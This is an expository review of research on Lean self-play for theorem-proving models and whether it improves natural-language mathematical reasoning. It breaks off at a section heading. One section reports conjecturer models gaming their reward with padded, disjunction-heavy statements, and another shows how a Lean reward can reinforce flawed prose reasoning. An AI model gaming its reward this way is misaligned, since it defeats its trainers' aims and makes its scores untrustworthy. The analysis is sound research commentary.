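# Does self-play in Lean improve mathematical reasoning in natural language?

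## What is Lean self-play, and what would count as transfer?

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A person or a machine writes a mathematical proof as code, and Lean checks every step. Lean self-play is a way of training language models in which a model makes up statements in Lean, tries to prove them, and learns from the proofs that Lean accepts. Nobody has to write proofs for the invented statements or grade the attempts.

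Most mathematics, however, is written in natural language. Textbooks, exam answers and research papers are prose with formulas, and people who ask a chatbot a mathematical question expect an answer in the same form. It is an open question whether training in Lean makes a model better at this informal mathematics. The training might teach a model to reason, or it might teach it little more than how to write Lean.

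### What Lean checks

A Lean theorem has two parts, a statement and a proof. The statement declares the objects involved, such as a natural number n, and then makes a claim about them. The proof usually consists of tactics, which are commands that transform the current goal or close it. For example, `rw` rewrites the goal with a known equation, and `ring` proves identities that follow from the rules of algebra. Some tactics also run a search. Proofs also draw on Mathlib, a large community library of definitions and proved theorems. Once the proof is complete, Lean's type checker verifies that it establishes the stated claim, and reports an error if it doesn't (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026, *FormalRewardBench*).

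Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement it is given, not whether the statement is deep or means what its author intended. Statements with unintended meanings turn up even in careful work. For *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), an early study of training a prover in Lean, Polu, Han and colleagues translated 327 exercises into Lean by hand. One exercise has f(x) = Ax + B and g(x) = Bx + A, with A and B different, and asks for A + B under a further condition. The Lean version printed in the paper's appendix assigns both formulas to f. Setting x = 0 then gives f(0) = B and f(0) = A, which contradicts the assumption that A and B differ, and any claim follows from a contradiction. The model's proof uses x = 0. Lean was right to accept it, since the statement as written is true. The paper's comment presents this as an example of several non-trivial reasoning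 steps in a row, but the proof seems to rely on the contradiction created by a typing error.

### One theorem in two languages

The first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for a proof that the fraction (21n+4)/(14n+3) is irreducible for every natural number n. In other words, 21n+4 and 14n+3 have no common factor larger than 1. The entire solution given by Scholes (1998), in *IMO 1959*, is one line:

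$$3(14n+3) - 2(21n+4) = 1$$

A competent reader fills in the missing steps. Suppose a natural number d divides both 21n+4 and 14n+3. Then d also divides 3(14n+3) and 2(21n+4), so it divides their difference, (42n+9) − (42n+8) = 1. Therefore, d must be 1.

In Lean, the statement and a short proof should look like this:

```lean
theorem no_common_factor (n : ℕ) :
    Nat.Coprime (21 * n + 4) (14 * n + 3) := by
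  rw [← Nat.isCoprime_iff_coprime]
  push_cast
  exact ⟨-2, 3, by ring⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement that, for any natural number n, the two expressions are coprime. The three lines after it are the proof, and the last one contains the mathematical idea. Mathlib defines `IsCoprime x y` to mean that a·x + b·y = 1 for some a and b. Supplying −2 and 3 for a and b therefore reduces the theorem to Scholes's identity, which `ring` verifies. Finding those two numbers is mathematical work whether the proof is in Lean or natural language. The Lean proof omits the argument about a common divisor d because a library theorem already contains it.

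The two lines above it are Lean technique. Mathlib has a separate definition of coprimality for natural numbers, `Nat.Coprime`, and the theorem `Nat.isCoprime_iff_coprime` connects it to the general one. The `rw` line uses that theorem to move the problem to the integers, and `push_cast` then tidies the expressions. The move matters because −2 is not a natural number, and because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2(21n+4) − 3(14n+3) comes out as 0 instead of −1. *Visored* (2026), which describes a prover for mathematics in a restricted form of natural language, includes a competition problem whose literal Lean translation is false for this reason, so whoever writes the Lean has to know to switch to the integers first.

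In Lean, technique can take more work than the mathematical idea. On the Lean community's forum, a user called tsuki (2025), in *How to apply `gcd_dvd_iff_exists`*, asked for help with a variant of the problem. Tsuki's file already contained the identity, which Scholes gives as a full solution, but tsuki could not get from it to the claim that the greatest common divisor is 1. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out that the library lemma tsuki wanted to use concerned a different definition of the greatest common divisor from the one in the goal. Another user then suggested a different mathematical argument for this step, which doesn't use the identity. It subtracts repeatedly, as in Euclid's algorithm: 21n+4 is (14n+3) + (7n+1), and 14n+3 is 2(7n+1) + 1.

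This trouble is not limited to beginners. Lacker (2020), who formalized the problem for Mathlib's archive, reported in *1959 problem 1* that he had spent longer looking up the definition of "coprime" than solving the problem. In the same discussion, Mario Carneiro said he had at first thought the problem claimed that the fraction is a prime number. If he had written a Lean statement based on that reading, Lean could not have detected the mismatch between the statement and the original problem.

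### How a model trains on Lean

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to imitate examples, here Lean statements with their proofs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes many proofs, Lean checks them, and training makes outputs like the accepted ones more likely. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model specialized in Lean, was trained with both. Its developers fine-tuned the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B on about 1.8 million formal examples, then used RL on Lean data alone, according to *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

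The usual measure of success is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Chung and colleagues report pass@32 on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems stated in Lean. Qwen3-32B solved 14.34% of them, the model after SFT 84.02%, and the model after RL 87.70%. Scores rise with k. The best model of Polu and colleagues, which is small by present standards, solved 29.6% of the miniF2F test problems with one attempt and 36.6% with 64. A high pass@k is useful in Lean because the checker identifies which attempts worked, whereas with prose proofs somebody still has to find the correct one among the k.

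Lean's reward in RL is all or nothing, so a proof that fails at its last step earns the same zero as a hopeless one, as Ulusan and colleagues point out. In the example above, a model that found −2 and 3 but misremembered the name of the library theorem would get no credit for the idea. RL therefore pushes a model to improve its mathematics and its Lean technique together, and the reward alone does not show which has improved.

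Both kinds of training need statements to prove. In a game such as chess or Go, self-play supplies an opponent that gets stronger as the player does. Polu and colleagues observe that a prover has no such opponent. It faces a set of statements, and when these are too hard, the setup doesn't produce easier ones to start with. They addressed this with the hand-translated exercises and a program that generates inequalities of graded difficulty.

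In Lean self-play, a conjecturer proposes new statements and a solver tries to prove them. These can be separate models or two roles of a single network. The conjecturer is useful when its statements are hard enough to teach the solver something but easy enough that the solver sometimes proves them, and systems differ in how they do this. The conjecturer has to write statements that Lean can parse, but as the misprinted exercise shows, a provable statement can still have no real mathematical content.

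### What would count as transfer

Transfer is a change in a model's informal performance caused by its formal training. In the simplest case, researchers train a copy of a model on Lean, then give the original and the copy the same problems in prose. Transfer is positive if the Lean-trained copy does better, zero if it does equally well, and negative if it does worse. Causation is hard to establish because a training run often includes prose data as well, and the effect of that data has to be separated from the effect of the Lean training.

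Informal performance covers two abilities, and a model could improve at one without improving at the other. One is reaching the correct final answer, which a computer can check against an answer key. The other is writing a proof that a competent reader accepts, which requires every step to be valid and clear.

A problem from the 1990 American Invitational Mathematics Examination shows how different solving a problem on paper can be from proving it in Lean. It gives the values 3, 7, 16 and 42 for ax+by, ax²+by², ax³+by³ and ax⁴+by⁴, and asks for ax⁵+by⁵. On paper, one can use x+y and xy to express each value in terms of the previous two, solve for x+y = −14 and xy = −38, and compute 42·(−14) − 16·(−38) = 20. The Lean version in miniF2F supplies the 20 and requires only a proof that it is correct, as Polu and colleagues note. Their model proved it by calling `nlinarith`, a tactic that searches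 for proofs of inequalities and equations, with four hints. Because the exercise doesn't reward finding the 20, Lean training of this sort resembles proof writing more than answer finding. Even the resemblance to proof writing is partial, since a call to `nlinarith` doesn't explain the argument to a human reader.

A model can also use Lean as a tool while it answers. It might draft a solution, translate a doubtful step into Lean, run the checker and correct any mistake before replying. This could make its prose answers much better, but it would not count as transfer here, because the improvement disappears without Lean. Transfer means a change in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that improves its answers even when it uses no outside software. A gain from writing Lean code in the chain of thought (the reasoning before the answer) would count if nothing runs the code,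 because the model is still working from its weights alone.

The benefit of training can depend on access to a tool, though. Chung and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT version of Goedel-Prover-V2 on 100 examples of searching Mathlib with questions in ordinary language. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems in Lean, pass@32 rose from 21.51% to 25.81%, and 45 of the 48 problems solved had a proof that used a theorem from the search. Chung and colleagues attribute the gain to theorems that the model could not produce on its own, so the changes to its weights mostly taught it to look things up. A test of transfer to prose has to rule out the possibility that Lean-trained weights help only when the model can use Lean.

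### Mathematical reasoning or Lean skill

There are two competing hypotheses about what a model learns from Lean training. The reasoning hypothesis is that it learns mathematics, such as which intermediate claim to aim for, when to split into cases, and which numbers to try. This knowledge should also help it reason in natural language. The Lean-skill hypothesis is that it mainly learns the names in the library, the differences between number types, and which tactic closes which goal. These skills have no use outside Lean, and a model that practises them for long enough may get worse at other things.

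Polu and colleagues offer some support for the reasoning hypothesis. They found that their model could give `nlinarith` expressions that appear nowhere in the goal, and they suggest that this takes a good deal of mathematical intuition. The model proved a 1964 IMO inequality about the sides of a triangle this way in a single line, with the hint that the squares of the differences between the sides are not negative. Their interpretation is generous, because squares of differences also appear as hints in the proofs of the 1961 IMO problem and the examination problem above, and they note that several of the hints in these proofs are superfluous. A model that had only learned to give squares to `nlinarith` would produce much the same proofs. Proofs where the model has to name a specific object or state an intermediate claim, as with −2 and 3, are better evidence because no tactic in them makes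 the choice for it.

Lean's tactics can do much of the mathematics in a proof, which supports the Lean-skill hypothesis. *Visored* includes the claim that the greatest common divisor of 20! and 200000 is 40000. A person would factor 200000 as 2⁶·5⁵, see that 20! has at least six factors of 2 but only four factors of 5, and get 2⁶·5⁴. The Lean proof is the tactic `native_decide`, which has the computer calculate the answer. Writing that proof requires knowing that the similar tactic `decide` runs out of time on numbers this large. The jump on miniF2F from 14% to 84% also fits the hypothesis. When Chung and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write Lean proofs with the search tool, only about 0.4% of them compiled, so a large part of what SFT added must have been the ability to write working Lean.

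Ulusan and colleagues tested whether models can recognize correct Lean proofs. They showed models 250 pairs of proofs, one correct and one flawed, and counted an answer only if the model picked the correct proof in both orders of presentation. Random guessing would score 25%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialized prover, scored 9.4%, while a model of about the same size that was trained to judge answers in general, with no special training in Lean, scored 42.8%. The prover chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it was picking the first proof almost regardless of content. An inability to recognize correct Lean proofs might suggest that little of a prover's skill transfers to prose, but this prover may instead have lost the ability to compare two texts on request, in which case its score is little evidence of how well it understands proofs.

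## How does Lean self-play train a model, and what have its gains been?

Lean self-play builds on an older method called expert iteration, in which a model tries to prove a fixed list of statements, trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, and then tries the list again. Polu and colleagues ran eight rounds of this on about 25,000 theorems from Mathlib. The share of Mathlib theorems outside the training set that the model could prove in a single search rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. The improvement was roughly logarithmic, so each further gain took more rounds than the one before.

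Expert iteration stalls once the remaining statements are too hard, since a failed proof gives the model nothing to imitate. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) reports an extreme case from a run in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The model wrote 2.5 million attempted proofs for about 79,000 unproved statements, but only 131 were correct, and training on so few had almost no effect. Yet the model proved at least 47% of the statements it invented itself. Self-play is a way to keep supplying statements that the model can sometimes prove.

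### One round, step by step

STP stands for Self-play Theorem Prover. A single model acts as both conjecturer and solver, and a round of training in Lean goes like this:

1. The conjecturer reads a theorem that the model has already proved, its proof, and usually a lemma that the proof uses. It writes a new statement related to them.
2. The solver writes 32 proofs of each new statement. It also writes 32 proofs of each statement in the original dataset that it has not proved yet.
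3. Lean checks every proof, with a limit of 200 seconds for each.
4. The solver trains on the proofs that Lean accepted.
5. The conjecturer trains on those of its own statements that turned out to have the right difficulty.

Without the new statements, steps 2 to 4 would be ordinary expert iteration. In an example from Dong and Ma, the conjecturer started from the inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)², for x between 0 and 1, and proposed that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. The new statement is harder but can be proved with similar techniques (expanding the power and using x ≥ 0), so it is a reasonable exercise for a solver that can already prove the original.

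STP treats a statement as the right difficulty if between one and eight of the solver's 32 proof attempts succeed. If none succeeds, the statement may be false or merely too hard, and the failures don't reveal which. If more than a quarter succeed, the solver has little left to learn from it. As the solver improves, its successes on a statement might rise from five in 32 to 20, so the conjecturer has to find harder statements to keep earning rewards. The two roles cooperate, because the conjecturer does well only if the solver sometimes succeeds. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* calls them "asymmetric but cooperative" and notes that most existing theory of self-play is about adversaries.

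Difficulty alone is a crude test of a good exercise, so Dong and Ma added three other criteria. The accepted proof must use the lemma given to the conjecturer, which keeps the new statement close to the old one. A filter removes the 20% of statements with the shortest proofs relative to their own length, because a long claim with a very short proof is usually padded. Finally, training gives more weight to statements that resemble the unproved ones in the dataset. Dong and Ma added this weighting after early runs in which the conjecturer drifted towards algebraic manipulation, even when its starting theorem was about number theory.

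### What STP gained

Dong and Ma started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model already specialized in Lean. Their main dataset was LeanWorkbook, which contains 89,221 distinct problems machine-translated from natural language into Lean. Over 48 rounds, the model wrote 3.6 million statements and 241 million proofs, totaling 51.3 billion tokens. By the end it had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with about 13% for the best earlier result with expert iteration.

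The 28.5% is better than it looks because many of the translated statements cannot be proved. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved ones by hand and found that 13 were unprovable, for example because the original problem left out an assumption. From this small sample, they estimate that a perfect solver would prove between 38.7% and 68.5% of the dataset.

They also tested the final model on benchmarks. The scores below are pass@3200, on high-school competition problems (miniF2F) and undergraduate problems (ProofNet):

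| Model | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, the starting model | 53.3% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, the same model after ordinary RL | 54.9% | 22.0% |
| STP, with LeanWorkbook as the only dataset | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| STP, with validation problems from both benchmarks added | 65.0% | 23.9% |

Self-play added nearly 12 points on miniF2F and about 3 on ProofNet. The gains probably differed because LeanWorkbook contains many inequalities, which are much closer to miniF2F's competition problems than to the undergraduate topology and analysis in ProofNet. So even within Lean, the model improved most on mathematics similar to what it had trained on. It also solved eight of the 644 undergraduate competition problems in PutnamBench, two more than the previous best.

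At the end of the run, Dong and Ma retrained the model on its collected proofs, once with the proofs of invented statements and once without. Including them raised pass@128 on miniF2F and ProofNet by about 2 to 3 points.

### Self-play from axioms alone

STP begins with a model already trained on a lot of mathematics. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) tried self-play without that training. Their system, Minimo, starts with random weights and the axioms of a single field (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory). It works in Peano, a formal environment simpler than Lean, where each proof step is a choice from a finite list.

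A model with random weights would write gibberish, so Minimo limits the model, at each point in a statement, to continuations that can still end in a well-formed claim. Most of the resulting claims are false or too hard for the solver, which at first proves only 10–20% of them. Minimo also checks each failed proof search for other statements it proved along the way. For instance, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 cannot succeed, but it may produce a proof of 2 + 1 = 3, which then becomes a training example for both conjecturer and solver. When Poesia and colleagues removed this step, the conjecturer got stuck on easy statements.

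Each run had only five rounds of 200 statements, but the model steadily improved on two sets of human-written theorems it had not trained on. One set had 35 theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene, and the other had ten from the Natural Number Game, a popular introduction to Lean. Only the final version of the model could prove that succ(n) + m = succ(n + m), where succ(n) is the number after n. The proof requires induction on the right variable.

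Minimo's own statements were less impressive. In group theory, the statement with the longest proof in the last round was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the identity element, so both sides equal e. Poesia and colleagues explain that Minimo cannot reuse theorems in later proofs, so the easiest way for it to make a statement harder is to make it longer.

### How a conjecturer exploits its reward

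Larger systems have a similar problem, even with all of Mathlib to draw on. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that in long runs the conjecturer learns to earn its reward with artificially complicated statements, from which the solver learns nothing useful. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) also examines whether self-play can keep extending what a solver can prove, but Bailey and colleagues studied the question experimentally.

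In their runs, the typical bad statement was a long disjunction, a claim of the form "A or B or C". A disjunction is true if any one of its parts is true, so the solver has to find a part that works among several that may not. That can make the success rate low but not zero, as the reward requires, even if the mathematics in each part is trivial.

Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), changes the conjecturer's task in two ways. First, the conjecturer sees a specific problem that the solver has not yet solved, and has to write a simpler statement that would help with it. Second, a third copy of the model, called the guide, grades the statement. The reward is a product:

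$$R_{\text{synth}} = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

The solver makes eight attempts at each statement. If s is the fraction that succeed, R_solve is 1 − s, except that it is zero if no attempt succeeds or if s is among the highest 30% in the current batch, which counts as too easy. If the solver succeeds in two of its eight attempts and the statement is not in that top 30%, s is 0.25 and R_solve is 0.75. If the guide gives the statement 0.8 out of 1, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A harder statement that the solver proves only once has an R_solve of 0.875, but if the guide gives it 0.4, the reward is 0.35. Before training, SGS rescales the rewards in each batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

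As the guide, the model grades its own statements using a rubric. A statement can earn up to five points for relevance to the unsolved problem, and up to three more for having a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions. If the conclusion is very complex, for example because it strings together several unrelated alternatives, the grade is zero even if the statement is relevant. Bailey and colleagues developed the rubric by looking for flaws in the statements from a long trial run and instructing the guide to penalize them.

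### What SGS gained

All three roles in SGS started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a Lean prover with 7 billion parameters. It needed a little fine-tuning before it could act as the guide, because its Lean training had left it poor at following instructions. The problems came from Goedel-Pset-V1, a large collection of machine-translated competition and textbook problems. Bailey and colleagues removed those that were easy or seemed impossible, leaving 3,323.

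The solver attempted the whole set in each of more than 200 rounds. The run had far more rounds than STP's 48 but less text, at a little over 6 billion tokens. It used up to 64 GPUs to write proofs and up to 128 machines' worth of CPU jobs to check them.

 

To compare methods, Bailey and colleagues tracked the share of problems solved at least once and fitted a curve to it:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

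Here C is the number of proofs and statements generated so far, R₀ is the share solved at the start, C_mid is the value of C at which the curve is halfway up, and B controls how steeply it rises. As C grows, the curve approaches A, the share the method would solve with unlimited compute. For SGS, A was 67.1%, 7% higher than for the best version of ordinary RL on the same problems. SGS passed the limit predicted for RL in fewer than 80 rounds. It also overtook STP, but only after about a million generations.

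SGS eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that RL alone did not solve in one run of 4 million generations. The comparison somewhat favours SGS, partly because it had 8 million generations. Bailey and colleagues also selected the problems because RL failed on them in that one run, and a second RL run would probably have solved a few of them too.

After 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times its size, solved with four attempts at each. By then the small model had trained on these same problems for close to 200 rounds, with eight attempts at each problem per round, so it had made well over a thousand attempts at the hardest ones. The large model had not trained on the set. The result is good evidence that self-play can make up for size on a fixed list of problems, but it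 doesn't show that the small model is better at mathematics in general.

Bailey and colleagues also removed parts of SGS to see which ones mattered. Without the guide, over 80% of the generated statements ended up with disjunctions as conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems. Their conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. With the guide, both measures stayed close to normal, which is not very surprising because the guide's rubric penalizes exactly these features. The effect on the solver is a better test of whether the guide helps, and it was modest. Without the guide, the predicted ceiling fell from 67.1% to 65.5%, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1%. However, the version with the guide was ahead at every point in the run.

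Showing the conjecturer an unsolved problem mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the guide and the unsolved problem, the conjecturer still wrote plenty of statements of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better than with RL alone. Difficult exercises on random subjects apparently didn't help with the target problems. This matters for transfer because natural-language mathematics is further from the training problems than one Lean theorem is from another.

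The solver can also cause a collapse. Under CISPO, a different RL method, the solver soon began to write nearly the same proof each time, so its eight attempts at a statement tended to all succeed or all fail. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and self-play ended up no better than CISPO alone. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on problems it solved in at most half of its attempts.

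### Conjecturers that do not learn

The simplest way to stop a conjecturer from exploiting its reward is not to train it. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad problems, takes this approach on problems it can't solve. It trains its solver on variants of each problem, while the Gemini model that writes the variants stays fixed, as Bailey and colleagues note. This differs from full self-play because the variants don't adapt to the solver.

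Bailey and colleagues tried a fixed conjecturer in their own setup. It beat RL alone but did worse than SGS, with or without the guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of statements that the conjecturer could write, so fewer of them were useful. This doesn't show that AlphaProof would benefit from training its conjecturer, because Gemini is far better at writing problems than the fixed conjecturer in the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover that at first produced a usable format only about half the time.

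Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, used OpenAI's o3, a strong general model, in this role. They prompted it with 40 files from Mathlib and asked for similar theorems. It produced 12,289 statements, of which 3,776 were valid, new and too hard for `aesop`, one of Lean's automatic tactics. They then trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B with RL on 192 statements about interiors and closures in topology, and later added 121 about semi-open sets, a related notion.

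On the original 192 statements, the share of the model's proofs that Lean accepted rose from 9% to 22%, but the number of statements it could prove at least once in 128 attempts rose only from 47 to 50. Training mostly made the model more reliable at theorems it could already prove. Onda and colleagues also tested it on 14 statements about alpha-open sets, whose definition differs from that of semi-open sets by a single extra operation. It proved nine of them both before and after training, although slightly more of its individual proofs succeeded afterward. The test is weak because it has so few statements, but it gives no sign that the training carried over even to a closely related concept in Lean.

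### What the scores measure

All of these gains are in formal proving. Bailey and colleagues report no score on natural-language problems anywhere in their paper. They suggest that a learned verifier could replace Lean for mathematics in prose, but did not try it. Dong and Ma evaluate STP on LeanWorkbook, miniF2F, ProofNet and PutnamBench, where every problem is a formal statement that needs a formal proof. Onda and colleagues test only Lean proofs. Minimo was not trained on any English, so it has no informal ability that could improve. These results therefore don't show whether Lean self-play helps, harms or doesn't affect natural-language reasoning.

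Some of the headline figures don't measure general ability in Lean either. STP's 28.5% and the predicted 67.1% for SGS are shares of the training problems, and a problem counts as solved if the model proved it at any time during the run. Such figures are a fair measure of how many theorems a method can prove with a given amount of compute. STP's benchmark scores and Minimo's results on textbook theorems are better evidence of how a method's final model would do on a new theorem.

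The improvement could still be partly in mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B could already write working Lean before self-play began, unlike the general model that Chung and colleagues fine-tuned, so basic syntax cannot explain much of their later gains. They must have learned something else, and some of it may be mathematics.

The gain may also be a better command of Lean's tactics. Dong and Ma noticed that a few lemmas appeared often in the proofs they fed to the conjecturer, especially `sq_nonneg`, the lemma that a square is never negative, so they limited each lemma to a tenth of the conjecturer's inputs. In the sample proofs they print, `sq_nonneg` appears as a hint to `nlinarith`. The solver may therefore partly be learning which squares to suggest to that tactic, as the model of Polu and colleagues may have done.

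The obvious way to test whether self-play improves reasoning in natural language is to give a model the same prose problems before and after self-play. This is possible for STP because Dong and Ma have released their trained model. But a specialized prover is poorly suited to this test, because it may fail a question in English only because it answers in Lean.

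## What could a model learn from Lean that helps it reason in prose?

Training in Lean can improve a model's reasoning in prose only by teaching it something that both formal and informal mathematics use. Several things could transfer this way, and each would lead to improvements in different areas.

### Skills that could carry over

The most obvious skill a model could learn is breaking a problem into lemmas. With Lean's `have` command, the model states an intermediate claim, proves it, and then uses it to prove the main goal. A model that learns which claims are worth stating should improve most on long prose problems, where the difficulty is working out the intermediate steps, and very little on short ones.

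Lean checks that a set of lemmas implies the goal, but not that the lemmas are easier to prove than the goal. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro splits Lean goals into lemmas. On one problem from the 2025 Putnam competition, Gemini unfolded the definitions in a goal and then folded them back up, so the lemma it proposed was the original goal. Lean accepted the step, since any claim implies itself. The system solved this problem only when a language model reviewed the proposed lemmas first. In self-play, a circular plan gets no reward because it never leads to a finished proof.

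Lean also forces a model to keep track of assumptions and cases. It rejects a proof that omits a case or uses an assumption outside the case where it holds. If this habit carries over to prose, it should improve written proofs more than final answers, because a final answer can be correct even when the solution skips a case.

A related skill is noticing gaps. Lean rejects a proof with a missing step even when the conclusion is true, so training might make a model quicker to notice when an argument doesn't prove its conclusion. If so, the model should get better at finding errors in both its own proofs and other people's. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B could not pick the correct Lean proof from a pair, which is some evidence against this, though it may only have lost the ability to compare texts.

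Revising after an error is harder to learn from self-play. In STP and SGS, the solver makes separate attempts at a statement, so it gets little practice at repairing a failed one. Kung and colleagues tested revision on 30 olympiad-style problems in Lean. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, solved six in 128 separate attempts, but 11 when it made one attempt and revised it up to 20 times using Lean's error messages. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a specialized prover, solved three with separate attempts and two with revision. That drop is too small to mean much, but the prover did not gain from feedback as Gemini did.

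On the Lean-skill hypothesis, training adds little beyond library names, syntax and tactics, so Lean scores should rise while prose scores stay the same.

*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tested how much models depend on familiar names. It used 68 theorems from the Natural Number Game, where only basic tactics are available, and scrambled the names of all the definitions and theorems. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became significantly less accurate. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did not, so it can apparently prove simple facts about arithmetic without recognizing the names. However, the general reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 showed no significant drop either, so the robustness may come from training in long chains of thought rather than in Lean.

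Scrambling names is also a mild test, because the logical structure stays the same. For *MathAdv* (2026), Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues had experts rewrite 30 problems to look different but need the same reasoning. For example, a problem about proving that the weighted averages of three points form a certain triangle became one about proving that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points. Most models solved the originals substantially more often than the rewritten versions. A model that had learned the underlying mathematics should lose less accuracy when problems are rewritten this way, and moving from Lean to prose is a bigger change.

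### Provers that think before they write

Some provers output only Lean code, so training can improve their prose only through whatever the model uses internally for both languages. Other provers first write a chain of thought in natural language, so they practise something close to ordinary mathematical prose on every problem.

*Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained an early prover of the second type, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes a short thought before each tactic. Human-written Lean proofs don't contain such thoughts, so Lin and colleagues showed GPT-4 about 52,000 proof steps with their correct tactics and had it write reasoning that could lead to each tactic. Fine-tuning on these thoughts raised the model's pass@32 on miniF2F from 29.5% to 32.8%. A round of expert iteration on proofs together with their thoughts raised it to 34.0%.

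Without thoughts, expert iteration took the model from 29.5% to 30.7%. Learning from Lean's proof checks thus added 1.2 points, or about three problems, with or without thoughts, and the rest of the advantage came from GPT-4's thoughts. This is evidence that prose helps a model write Lean, but it doesn't show that Lean improved the prose, because Lin and colleagues scored only the Lean proofs.

Kimina-Prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2, all from 2025, write a long chain of thought before the proof. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with Goedel-Prover-SFT, an older model of the same size that writes only code. With 16 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 51.6% of miniF2F and Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 36.9%. The chain of thought may explain only part of the gap, since DeepSeek-Prover-V2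 was also trained with RL and had an output limit eight times as long. If Lean training does improve reasoning in prose, the improvement should appear first in provers that think in prose.

### How a reward for Lean reaches the prose

Call the statement x, the thought c and the Lean proof y. The probability that the model writes both c and y is the probability of the thought times the probability of the proof given that thought. In logarithms, this becomes a sum:

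$$\log p(c,y\mid x) = \log p(c\mid x) + \log p(y\mid x,c)$$

RL changes the model's weights to raise the average reward. Let R(y) be 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't, and let ∇ stand for the direction in which a change to the weights increases a quantity fastest. Then

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log p(c\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log p(y\mid x,c)\big]$$

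The same reward multiplies both terms. An accepted proof therefore makes the thought before it more likely too, although Lean never checks the thought.

Now let q(c) be the probability that Lean accepts the proof the model writes after thought c. Averaged over those proofs, the first term is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q(c)\,\nabla \log p(c\mid x)\big]$$

Training thus favours thoughts that tend to lead to accepted proofs. Such thoughts are often good mathematics. In the coprimality example, finding −2 and 3 in the thought makes success far more likely. But q(c) is not the probability that the thought is correct. If the model succeeds equally often after a sound thought and a flawed one, the reward favours neither. If success doesn't depend on the thought, this term averages out to zero, so the reward doesn't push the model towards any particular thoughts.

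Suppose a model has to prove that 2xy ≤ x² + y² for all real numbers x and y. It might think: "(x − y)² = x² − xy + y², and a square is never negative, so the claim follows." The expansion is wrong, because the middle term should be −2xy. Even if it were right, it would give only xy ≤ x² + y². The model then writes:

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) : 2 * x * y ≤ x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
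```

Lean accepts this proof. The hint is only that (x − y)² is not negative, and `nlinarith` correctly expands the square itself. The reward then reinforces the whole output, including the false step. Lin and colleagues give a real example in which the model's thought contains a calculation error and `nlinarith` does the calculation. They present this as a benefit of combining a language model with Lean. It is a benefit if the aim is a Lean proof, but a grader would mark the prose version wrong.

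The result would be different if the model had copied its false step into the proof:

```lean
  have h : (x - y) ^ 2 = x ^ 2 - x * y + y ^ 2 := by ring
```

Here `ring` fails because the identity is false, so Lean rejects the proof and the thought gets no reward. Lean's reward can correct the prose only to the extent that the proof follows it step by step. Training should therefore carry over to prose better when proofs spell out their intermediate claims than when a search tactic finds most of the proof. An experiment could test this by banning such tactics during training.

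Errors can also disappear in translation. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls it "silent correction" when an invalid prose step becomes a true Lean statement. In tests of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean, experts judged that it misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so the dimensions of two matrices didn't match. A faithful translation would not compile in Lean, so the system fixed the mistake despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

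A prover that translates its own thoughts into Lean has a similar incentive, since only code that compiles can earn a reward. Even methods that use Lean to label individual prose steps have to guard against unfaithful translations. *FaithSieve* (2026) treats a Lean result as strong evidence about a step only if the Lean statement is faithful to the step and covers the same inference.

### Proving in prose and proving in Lean

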